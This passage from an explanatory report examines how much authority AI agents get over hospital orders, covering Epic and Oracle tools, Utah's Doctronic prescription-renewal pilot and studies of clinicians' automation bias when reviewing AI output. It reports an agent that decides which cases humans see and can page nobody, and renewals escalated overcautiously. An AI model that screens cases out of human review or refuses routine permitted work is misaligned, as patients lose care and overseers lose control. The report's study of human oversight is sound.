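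On the third level, the agent applies the hospital's potassium protocol, and the order reaches the nurse's list at 18:41. The protocol has a real advantage in that a committee debated its criteria before any patient was involved. This patient should be safe, because the protocol excludes people with weak kidneys. But if another hospital did his kidney tests, the agent may find no value and treat him as eligible, while a nurse who had talked to him might know that he isn't. The hospital can tell the agent to stop when a value is missing, but it cannot list every reason a nurse might hesitate. If a physician signs the order at 20:00, the patient has already swallowed the dose.

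On the fourth level, the agent picks the drug and the dose, issues the order, and pages the physician only if the case meets its criteria for an exception. Otherwise, nobody signs the order, before or after it is issued. The argument for this is strongest at night or where physicians are scarce, because waiting for a physician may delay the order. But the agent also decides which cases a person sees, so if it mistakes a dangerous case for a routine one, it pages nobody. Unless a state starts to license AI tools as practitioners, such an order would also lack a valid author in a US hospital, because federal rules require a practitioner's signature.

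### Products on sale in late 2026

Epic, a market leader in electronic patient records, released a tool called AI Charting in February 2026. It drafts the clinician's note, but descriptions of what it does with orders vary. According to TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live*, it recommends orders, which is the first level. TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion* describes it as queueing them up, which is the second. Corey Miller, a vice president at Epic, described it as "placing orders", which taken literally would be the fourth. He probably meant preparing them, and the second level is the most likely reading. A hospital can settle this by asking Epic what happens to a queued order if the clinician does nothing.

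All the figures on AI Charting come from Epic or its customers. At least seven organizations were using it at the February launch, and early users reported spending about 26% less time on paperwork after hours. One of them, a health plan in Wisconsin, cited Epic data showing that the tool saved up to 60 minutes a day. None of these figures measures whether the orders are right. Epic started with outpatient specialties, so the early figures are also weak evidence of how the tool would perform on a hospital ward.

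Another Epic tool comes closer to acting by itself. Radiologists often spot something unexpected on a chest X-ray and advise a follow-up. Jackie Gerhart, Epic's chief medical officer, told TechTarget that the tool can read this advice in the report, put the finding in the patient's record and schedule the appointment. This is the third level if the hospital has agreed in advance that such advice always leads to a booking, and the second if a clinician must confirm each one. Gerhart's description fits both.

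Booking the follow-up is easily missed when several people are involved, so automating it could do a lot of good. Automation also creates new risks, because the tool may miss advice that a radiologist phrased unusually, and a patient may not turn up for an appointment that no human made. The physician who ordered the X-ray used to have some reason to keep both problems in mind.

Epic said that its AI had driven early detection of lung cancer at The Christ Hospital in Cincinnati, at a rate of 69% compared with a national average of 46%. But a hospital that screens more people, or that already followed up its X-rays well, could beat the average without any software. Comparing the same hospital's rates before and after it switched the tool on would be better evidence, preferably with figures from someone who does not sell it.

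Epic's plans go further. Miller described a future version that would join in the visit, bringing up a patient's blood pressure history as the patient talks and checking which drug changes the insurer would cover. In October, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026) reported that the company was exploring such agents to reduce appointment delays. The agents are still being explored and have no level yet. Whether they belong on the second or the fourth will depend on who signs the orders from those visits.

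Epic also offers Agent Factory, which lets hospitals build their own agents, supply them with hospital policies and connect them to other systems. A hospital that does this becomes a developer as well as a deployer, so it can no longer say that the vendor chose the agent's level of authority.

The word "agent" in the name of Oracle's Clinical AI Agent doesn't indicate how much authority the tool has over orders. TechTarget's *Oracle Health expands Clinical AI Agent to nurses* describes a version for hospital nurses that finds information in the record on a spoken command, summarizes a patient's history and fills in chart entries from dictation. None of these functions places an order, so the tool falls below the first level of authority over orders. Its summaries can still affect orders, because a nurse who reads the summary instead of the record won't know to question a potassium dose if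 the summary omits the patient's kidney problems.

### What hospital executives hold back

Executives who spoke to the trade press in 2026 mostly drew the line at the second level. Richard Zane, chief medical and innovation officer at UCHealth in Colorado, said in Becker's *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026) that AI there can "prebuild orders, but a clinician must click 'accept'". UCHealth's paperwork and scheduling agents have no access to ordering, and staff can shut them off immediately. Zane attributed the limit to regulation, liability and culture, not to the models' capabilities. He expects agents to start in a shadow mode and gain more autonomy as they prove accurate.

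Others were more cautious. Hoag, a two-hospital system in California, had deployed no agents, and its chief digital officer, Kathy Azeez-Narain, said she would be sceptical of any health system that claimed full deployment. Joy Oh, the chief information officer at The Christ Hospital's network, said she would hesitate to use any agentic AI until auditing, governance and staff training were in place. Epic had been showing customers lung cancer figures from the same hospital. The vendor and its customer evidently describe the hospital's use of AI differently, though their statements need not conflict, since Oh may not count a tool that reads X-ray reports as "agentic".

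Executives at larger systems gave Becker's Hospital Review similar accounts. Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents, and Northwestern Medicine's vice president of information services said the field was "still in the first inning" for high-stakes clinical work.

These hospitals do let AI agents act alone in work they class as administrative. Yale New Haven Health requires a person in the loop for every clinical decision tool, but will let operational agents run by themselves, with periodic audits, once they pass set benchmarks. At Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital system based in Salt Lake City, AI agents in the call centre cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments. HonorHealth in Arizona has used them for follow-up after discharge and for testing before surgery.

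Dividing clinical from administrative work doesn't suit orders, because an administrative task such as booking an appointment is often how a hospital carries out an order for a scan. If an agent cancels the appointment because the patient asked for another day, and the scan is never rebooked, the order has failed as surely as the potassium order did, under rules the hospital wrote for office work. So a hospital that forbids agents to place orders may still depend on them to carry orders out. The accounts of this division also come from executives describing their own hospitals, and nobody has audited whether practice matches them.

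Zane's remark that the models could do more fits with research on the fourth level, most of which takes place in simulations. A paper in *Nature* tested an agent called MIRA, which ordered tests and drugs in a simulated patient record for 574 cases. Simulations are a sensible way to check whether an agent orders the right test or overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs, because mistakes there hurt nobody. But they cannot show whether anyone would carry out the orders, because no pharmacy has to find the drug, no nurse has to open the message, and no shift ends at 19:00. The agent in the potassium case would have done well in such a test, since both of its orders were correct.

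### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

The fourth level has been tried on real patients only outside hospitals. In early 2026, Utah began to let an AI system from Doctronic, a telehealth company, renew prescriptions. The patients take the drug at home without a nurse, and a clinician has already prescribed it at least once. The program is still relevant to hospitals because a government has agreed in writing that software may authorize drugs for individual patients, and because the plan moves one system up through the levels in stages, much as Zane proposes to do.

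The contract is public. Despite its title, all parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), in October 2025. Under it, a renewal goes like this:

1. The patient proves who she is through an outside identity service and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or its label.
2. The system checks a national database of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician.
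3. It asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and whether the patient has had the blood tests she should have had.
4. It applies clinical guidelines, and either sends the renewal to the pharmacy or escalates the case to a physician.
5. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

The system can renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* lists the price as $4 per renewal.

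### When the physician's review ends

The contract gives the software a different level of authority in each of three phases. In Phase One, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, so the system only prepares orders. In Phase Two, a physician reviews every renewal after it goes out, which resembles a standing order. In Phase Three, the system issues renewals on its own, and physicians review 5 to 10% of them each month.

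Accounts differ on when each phase ends. The contract puts the first 250 patients in Phase One and the next 1,000 in Phase Two. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, instead put the threshold at 250 prescriptions in each drug class, after which renewals in that class would be autonomous. *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article in Azra Bihorac's newsletter Nonalgorithmic, also counts by drug group, with 250 requests reviewed beforehand and 1,000 afterwards. The contract lists at least nine drug groups, so counting by group would require physicians to review at least 2,250 requests in advance, rather than the requests of 250 patients.

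The state said in April that the pilot was in Phase One. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the pilot was still in that phase on 6 July, that physicians reviewed every refill, and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. The phase after that date is uncertain, but figures published in October by KUER, a Utah public radio station, suggest that little can have changed by September, when the AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals. If renewals are counted separately for each group and only completed ones count, at most two of the nine groups could have reached 250. In November, Nonalgorithmic described the later phases as the pilot's design and did not report that any drug had reached them.

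On the best evidence, the pilot was still wholly or mainly in Phase One in the autumn of 2026. If someone says that software in Utah already prescribes by itself, it is worth asking for which drugs and since when. The contract's first twelve months ended in October, but it allows one extension of up to a year. The state has presumably granted one, since the newsletter described the service as still running in November.

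### The results so far

Utah released its first data in May. As TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports them, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. They thought 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

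| The system's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65, for which the physician wanted more information |
| Escalate (280) | 193 | 87, which the physician thought could have gone through |

The 65 matter most because in Phase Three those patients would get their drug without the missing information, and a monthly check of 5 to 10% of renewals would find only three to six of them. Most would probably come to no harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents at about three months. The company had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tried to trick the system found weaknesses, but the state judged that they posed little danger to ordinary users.

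Agreement is also a weaker test than it sounds, because the physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate from information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about fainting spells, the physician would not know about them either, and the two would still agree.

KUER published less favorable figures in October. According to Nonalgorithmic, the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data that Doctronic had reported to the state. From January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests, or about a quarter, which is hard to reconcile with the 72% from May. The October total may include people who gave up halfway or asked for a drug that was not on the list, but this is a guess. Among the renewals that physicians reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns on which both reviewers disagreed with the AI.

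Doctronic says its results show 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. The company also cites a study in which its treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 cases. A footnote in the contract lists both of Doctronic's founders among that study's authors. The cases were urgent-care visits, which are a different task from renewing a blood pressure drug. There is little independent evidence. The state has asked ten volunteer clinicians to review the company's data, and there is no official auditor.

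Another problem is that the contract lists what to measure, including agreement with physicians, but sets no figure that the system has to reach. The Utah Department of Commerce did set minimums for its second pilot, in which a company called Legion Health renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. Physicians must agree with the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% agreement in May would fall short, as would the 97% that Doctronic claims, although the two pilots may count agreement differently.

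### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that a refill is a clinical decision because someone has to reassess the dose, check for side effects and new drug interactions, and ask whether the drug still works. Without that review, it said, patients may stay on the wrong treatment for years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told KUER he feared "nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths" (*Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, 2026).

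The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was approving every renewal, that the system already had to ask the questions the board cared about, and that they could change or cancel the pilot if it did not meet its safety benchmarks. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed it before launch, but did not say what those reviewers had concluded overall.

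The board objected to where the program was going. The state's reply answers that objection only for the pilot as it stood in April, because the later phases remove the safeguard the state relied on.

Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) offered a better defence, arguing that critics compare the software with an ideal physician. In practice, a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests with little review of each, and pharmacists in most states can supply an emergency refill without reaching the prescriber. The memo also cites estimates that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and that around 125,000 American deaths a year are linked to not taking medicines as prescribed. A patient who would otherwise get no refill may be better off with an automatic one.

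This is a fair point, but the memo acknowledges its limits. An emergency physician who prescribes without a full record can at least examine the patient. For long-term drugs, according to the memo, the decision depends on changes over time that neither the prescription database nor a single chat reliably picks up. The state still decided against requiring access to patients' medical records. It recommended that Doctronic offer to retrieve the record or provide a free video visit, and note the reason if the patient declines both.

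The office reasoned that the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine blood tests. But the same memo proposes that patients taking chlorthalidone, a water pill on the list, have a recent blood test on file and a later visit to check their electrolytes, including potassium. It also calls for current laboratory values before the system renews certain blood thinners, and for the removal of flecainide, a heart rhythm drug. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers who described the general problem in *JAMA Internal Medicine*: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

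### Who answers under the contract

Every renewal carries the name of a prescriber. Under the contract, the state will not discipline a clinician who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber", provided that she has no direct contact with the patient or with another provider. The company presumably wanted this clause because few physicians would lend their names to thousands of decisions they had not made. The pharmacist still sees a name on the prescription, but the prescriber is no longer accountable to her licensing authority for it. The equivalent on a hospital ward would be an order that carried the day physician's signature but that she had never seen.

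The contract makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system, and harmed patients keep every legal remedy against the company. But the state exempted the system from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Although the company must log each decision for review, a patient with a complaint may find it harder than usual to show what happened.

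Doctronic says its malpractice insurance holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. In its terms of service, however, the company said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that any doctor-patient relationship existed, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, Utah proposed deleting the first two provisions for renewals and lifting the cap. Undated state slides list updated liability terms among the improvements to the pilot. But the *JAMA Internal Medicine* article, published at the end of August, still described terms that denied the relationship and capped damages, so it is unclear how much the company has changed its terms.

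In March, Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, wrote in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that the contract was unclear about what Doctronic would be responsible for if a prescribing error injured someone. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarizes two further criticisms, that there was no plan for an independent evaluation and that patients who skip the visit miss the preventive care that comes with it. The state has since gone some way towards addressing the first of these. It said it was exploring a role for outside auditors, according to Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026), an article that favours the pilot.

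Mello does not think the pilot is reckless, and in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she calls most of the drugs low-risk. She worries more about scope creep, in which people approve a small use of AI and soon find they have allowed a much larger one. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has already told the Associated Press that he would like the system to order tests and analyze the results, which are two of the steps in the potassium case.

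*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that Intermountain and University of Utah Health had joined the state's experiment, which by then included four companies. Other hospitals will treat patients whose prescriptions were renewed through the pilot. The day physician in the potassium case checked whether her patient was taking a water pill. If he was, she could until recently assume that whoever last renewed it had considered his kidneys. The contract requires Doctronic to tell the pharmacist that a renewal came from software, and a physician reading the patient's drug list on a ward months later needs to know this just as much.

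## Reviewing and signing orders that an AI tool prepared

Most hospitals that use AI to prepare orders have gone no further than the second level, where the tool fills in the order and a clinician signs it. How safe this is depends on what the clinician does before signing. Suppose the agent in the potassium case had failed to find the kidney tests and filled in the usual dose. The order would look complete, and for most patients it would be correct. To catch the error, the day physician would have to notice a problem that does not appear on her screen.

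### What the signature vouches for

Federal rules specify who may sign an order and how soon, but they let the clinician decide how much to read first. The pharmacist and the nurse take her signature to mean that a qualified person has thought about this patient. By signing the potassium order, she vouches that the result of 2.9 is real, the patient needs potassium tonight, the dose suits his kidneys, and nothing else he is getting makes it dangerous. If she signs without checking any of this, the order is still valid, and no one who handles it afterward can tell that she didn't check.

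To vouch honestly for an order the tool prepared, the signing clinician needs the same facts she would look up before writing it herself. She also needs to know where the tool tends to fail. She cannot tell from the order, for instance, whether the tool can read results from other hospitals.

Duke Health's *Comment* summarizes a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, who name four conditions for a clinician's judgement to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical ability to intervene. A hospital can check each condition separately. A night physician covering three wards has the authority to refuse an order but may have no time to assess it. European law will make hospitals responsible for some of these conditions, though the duties have not yet taken effect. *The EU AI Act*,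 a guide for healthcare facilities, tells them to name qualified staff to supervise each high-risk system and give those staff the authority and technical means to change it or switch it off.

### Writing an order and approving one

A blank dose field prompts the physician to look up the kidney tests, and a field that already contains a dose does not.

Oracle's Clinical AI Agent prepares orders for physicians, though its version for nurses places none. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent*, it uses the conversation with the patient to draft orders for laboratory tests, scans, prescriptions, follow-up appointments and referrals, which the physician then approves. When the physician mentions a drug, the system infers the likely dose, frequency and pharmacy from the patient's history, the physician's own favourites and the organization's standards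 (HLTH, 2026). The favourites and standards reflect what is usual, and the usual dose can be wrong for a patient with weak kidneys.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) compares this change to the arrival of autopilots in the 1970s and 1980s, when pilots went from flying the aircraft to monitoring it. AHRQ notes that pilots at first missed warnings, trusted the automation too much and lost some manual skill. Aviation reduced these problems through research, redesign and training.

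Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI software auditors that reviews the research on people, divides the resulting errors into following bad advice and missing what the aid did not flag. The physician might sign a dose that is too high, or fail to order a magnesium level because the agent did not suggest one. The omission is probably harder to catch. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, points out that a reviewer has to notice that something is missing when there are no wrong words on the page to correct.

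### How many errors reviewers catch

In the study closest to the task of approving a draft, Biro and colleagues (2025, summarized in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained errors. At least 13 physicians missed the errors in each, and on average a physician missed two thirds of the flawed drafts. Only one physician addressed all four. Physicians sent between 35 and 45% of the flawed drafts without any edits, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Even so, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

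This was a small simulation in one hospital system, with invented patients. Physicians who know their patients might do better, although they would also have other patients waiting. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending. That is mildly reassuring, but a clinician can make a message shorter and friendlier without checking the dose.

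Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, diagnosed six written cases. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians received error-free advice. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. The group given flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

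The same group put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the group with good advice. If the planted errors did not lower accuracy in the three clean cases, the group given bad advice was right in about 62% of the flawed ones. Some of these physicians had presumably never looked at the advice. The trial compared bad advice with good, so it cannot show whether they would have done better without AI.

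Experience helps reviewers catch wrong AI suggestions, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

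Bad advice may mislead a reviewer whoever gives it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice lowered accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person. A tired junior doctor's wrong draft could also mislead a senior doctor, but an AI tool could prepare 400 orders a day, far more than a junior doctor does.

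### What clinicians change in AI-prepared notes

Studies of real AI drafts have mostly looked at clinic notes, which often contain the plan that becomes an order. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which an AI tool listened to visits and drafted 7,545 notes. Physicians rated 356 of the drafts and found that 19 (5.3%) contained errors that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which nobody had proposed, and another gave the wrong dose of a drug. The physicians were volunteers rating their own visits in 2024, so the rate is weak evidence about today's tools.

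*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with the finished notes of 200 visits at another University of California hospital, in Irvine. Of the 713 edited passages the researchers coded, 40.0% contained changes to tests, procedures and laboratory orders, and 27.3% contained changes to drugs. In one example, a clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg. Clinicians evidently correct the parts of a draft that matter most for orders. But the researchers sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the study cannot show how many errors clinicians missed.

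Some errors are obvious. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Dutch-speaking cardiologists report that a tool turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the word for plant care, which anyone would catch. It is harder to notice that the usual dose of potassium is wrong for a patient with weak kidneys, because the order looks normal.

### Four hundred orders

Suppose a ward's software prepares 400 orders in a day, each needing a signature. The times below come from simple multiplication, and the last column is a rough estimate for a record system that shows each result on a separate screen.

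| Time per order | Time for 400 orders | What the reviewer can look up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 67 minutes | Nothing beyond the order itself: patient, drug, dose, route and time |
| 30 seconds | 3 hours 20 minutes | One result, such as the latest kidney test |
| 1 minute | 6.7 hours | The kidney test, yesterday's potassium and a glance at the drug list |
| 3 minutes | 20 hours | Recent notes as well, or a quick call to the nurse |

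A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each order can catch the wrong patient or an absurd dose, but not a plausible dose that is wrong for the patient's kidney function. With one minute per order, she can probably catch that error too, but reviewing all the orders takes most of a working day. If five physicians shared the orders, each would spend 80 minutes on them.

A hospital that buys an AI tool to save time on orders has to ask where the savings come from. Nothing is lost if physicians only type less. But much of the time it takes to write a careful order is spent looking things up, and a physician who repeats all of that for a prepared order saves less time than advertised. Correcting errors also takes time. Researchers at Dartmouth College studied AI-drafted replies to patients, and Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that mistakes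 and superfluous details can leave physicians with more editing.

Time pressure may also change how far people go along with a bad suggestion. In about 7% of cases in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, the AI led participants into errors they would otherwise have been unlikely to make. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, though the paper notes that there may have been too few to detect a difference. It did make participants rely more heavily on the AI's answer.

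Earlier research on drug alerts measured how clinicians respond to frequent on-screen prompts. In *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96% of safety warnings. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) judged about half of overrides appropriate. But clinicians also overrode 78% of the warnings about kidney function, and only 12% of those overrides were appropriate. Clinicians who review AI-prepared orders that are nearly always right could develop the same habit of clicking through, but a careless click would then approve a treatment rather than dismiss a warning.

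### Does a required signature protect patients?

In *Clinician in the loop*, published in the BMJ, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) report that the Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output before anyone uses it, though they argue against relying on that review. The case for a signature is that it puts a competent person in charge who can refuse and may know things that are missing from the record. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, add that a tool's accuracy across a population does not settle whether its advice suits a particular patient. But they also write that if a tool demonstrably reduces errors, a clinician who declines to use it without justification fails in her responsibility.

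*Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2026), a viewpoint published in *The Lancet* in June 2026, is the best-known attack on human review of AI output. They argue that such review "functions more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection", for three reasons. AI can spread existing inequities on a scale that no single clinician could. Oversight that relies on one supposedly neutral reviewer misses harms to people who are disadvantaged in several ways at once. Clinicians also work under constraints that prevent them from properly questioning the software's output. The second reason applies quite directly to orders. If a tool slightly underdoses pain relief for one group of patients, a physician who signs their orders one at a time may see nothing wrong with any of them.

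Toro-Tobon and colleagues stress the burden of disagreeing with an AI tool. In their example, a clinician examining a thyroid sees a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary care, while overriding it means extra documentation, a patient to reassure, and possible liability if the tool turns out to be right. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) summarizes an article by the legal scholar Nicholson Price, who also thinks that oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians.

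Physician review of an AI tool's work is more than symbolic. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians, nearly all qualified specialists, each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI tool's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they were right and the tool was wrong, they kept their answer 31 times out of 48. Human review also reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*.

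In the favourable studies, reviewers could usually compare the draft with their own judgment or memory. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had already committed to an answer, and a physician checking a note of her own visit remembers what the patient said. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study had only the message and whatever the simulation supplied, and most of them let the errors through. Because these studies are quite different, this explanation is more a hypothesis than a finding. If it is right, a physician's signature is a stronger check when she examined the patient that day than when she is covering for a colleague and has never met the patient.

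The critics have the stronger argument on the practical question, because a hospital cannot rely on a signature alone to catch a wrong dose that looks plausible. But reviewers do catch many errors, so the evidence does not support abolishing the review.

A more radical view is that human involvement makes decisions worse. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI alone can outperform people using the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives one explanation: physicians often dismiss correct suggestions in favour of their first impressions. These results come largely from test cases that supply the relevant facts. In the potassium case, a kidney test was missing, so the dose could be wrong even if the agent's reasoning was flawless.

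### What might make review work

Clinicians can save time by reviewing the riskiest orders more closely than the rest. If 40 of the 400 orders get three minutes each and the other 360 get ten seconds, the review takes three hours, less than half the time needed to give every order a minute. This works only if the sorting picks the right 40. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes systems that pass cases to a person according to preset criteria for uncertainty or exceptions, but only as a definition, and it gives no evidence that the criteria pick the right cases. In Utah, physicians wanted more information for 9% of the renewals that the software had recommended. Sorting by fixed rules is safer than relying on the tool's own confidence. A missing kidney test, for example, should be enough to give a potassium order the three-minute review.

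*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, gives some support for directing attention in this way. All of the physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which was deliberately wrong in three of them. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each piece of advice. That half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the cues as a package, so nobody knows which of them helped. Three other AI models supplied the ratings behind the traffic light, and a green light on a wrong order could well make things worse.

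**Showing where each field came from.** Sources can help a reviewer, but they can also lead her to accept errors. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians adopted 76.9% of the tool's correct answers when they judged that a citation supported the answer, and 34.0% when they saw no support. But when the tool was wrong, physicians kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases where the citation seemed supportive, compared with 23 of 25 where it did not. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign support at random, so the wrong answers with seemingly supportive citations may have been more convincing in themselves.

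Prose explanations have a poor record. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomized 111 medical students and found that misleading AI explanations lowered their accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out. These findings support showing the raw facts beside the dose on an order: the kidney test, its date, and the hospital that did it. If there is no test, the order should show "none found" in that space. A reviewer could read this within ten seconds, and it would help her more than a fluent paragraph on why the dose is appropriate.

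**Requiring a reason for high-risk orders.** It matters whether a physician must give a reason for signing an order or for rejecting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on a labelling task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort. A hospital that demands a written reason for every rejected order but accepts one click for a signature makes rejecting harder than signing, when it should be the reverse. It could instead ask the physician to justify signing in a few words that mention the patient's kidney function. If she can pick the reason from a menu, giving it will soon become just another click.

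A stronger version hides the AI's dose for a high-risk drug until the physician has entered her own. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding before seeing the AI's answer reduces over-reliance. Deciding first need not reduce the tool's benefit. A 2026 randomized trial reviewed in *AI Consilium* (2026) found that diagnosis improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The method does not catch a mistake that the physician and the AI both make. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate that clinicians uncritically accept an AI's agreement with their own wrong judgement in 5 to 30% of decisions.

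**Planted test errors.** A hospital could test reviewers by putting false orders in the approval queue, much as airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to see whether screeners notice. The system would have to block any false order that a physician signs. Researchers, including Biro and colleagues, have used planted errors to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, but that does not show that regular testing on a ward keeps reviewers alert. The results are more useful for judging a department's review process than for grading one physician, because small samples leave wide uncertainty. A physician who catches 6 of 10 errors has a true catch rate anywhere between about 26 and 88%, while catching 60 of 100 narrows the range to between about 50 and 70%.

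**Limits on volume.** If a physician has an hour a day for review and each order needs a minute, she can properly review 60 of 400 orders. The other 340 need more reviewers, or physicians have to write them as before. None of the trials above tested such a cap, and it could delay treatment, but a hospital that sets no cap is still choosing how much time each order gets.

### Signs that review has become nominal

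The record system can log how long each order stayed open, who changed it and who rejected it, but these numbers need careful interpretation. At Davis, physicians left 14.9% of 960 AI-drafted notes unedited. This doesn't necessarily mean they were careless, since physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated. Taylor and colleagues recommend watching for changes over time. If the share of unedited drafts rises while an independent check of a sample finds as many errors as before, reviewers have probably stopped checking the drafts.

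Other signs are easier to read:

- Physicians sign orders faster than anyone could read them, or sign them in batches.
- High-risk orders get no more time than routine ones.
- Nobody has rejected an order for weeks, yet pharmacists and nurses keep phoning about doses.
- Edits change the wording but never a drug, a dose or a test.
- Most signatures come in the last few minutes of a shift.
- Physicians sign orders for which the kidney test was missing, and the log shows that nobody went looking for it.

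Without the log, a manager can still check whether a physician reviewed an order by picking one signed in the past hour and asking the physician who signed it what the patient's kidney function was.

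## Making sure an order is carried out

Even if the day physician checks every fact and signs the right dose, the patient gets no potassium until somebody brings it to him. A correct order can still fail at any step after the signature.

### How a correct order fails

| What goes wrong | In the potassium case | What the physician sees |
|---|---|---|
| The order goes to the wrong place | It appears on the list of the ward the patient left this morning | A signed order |
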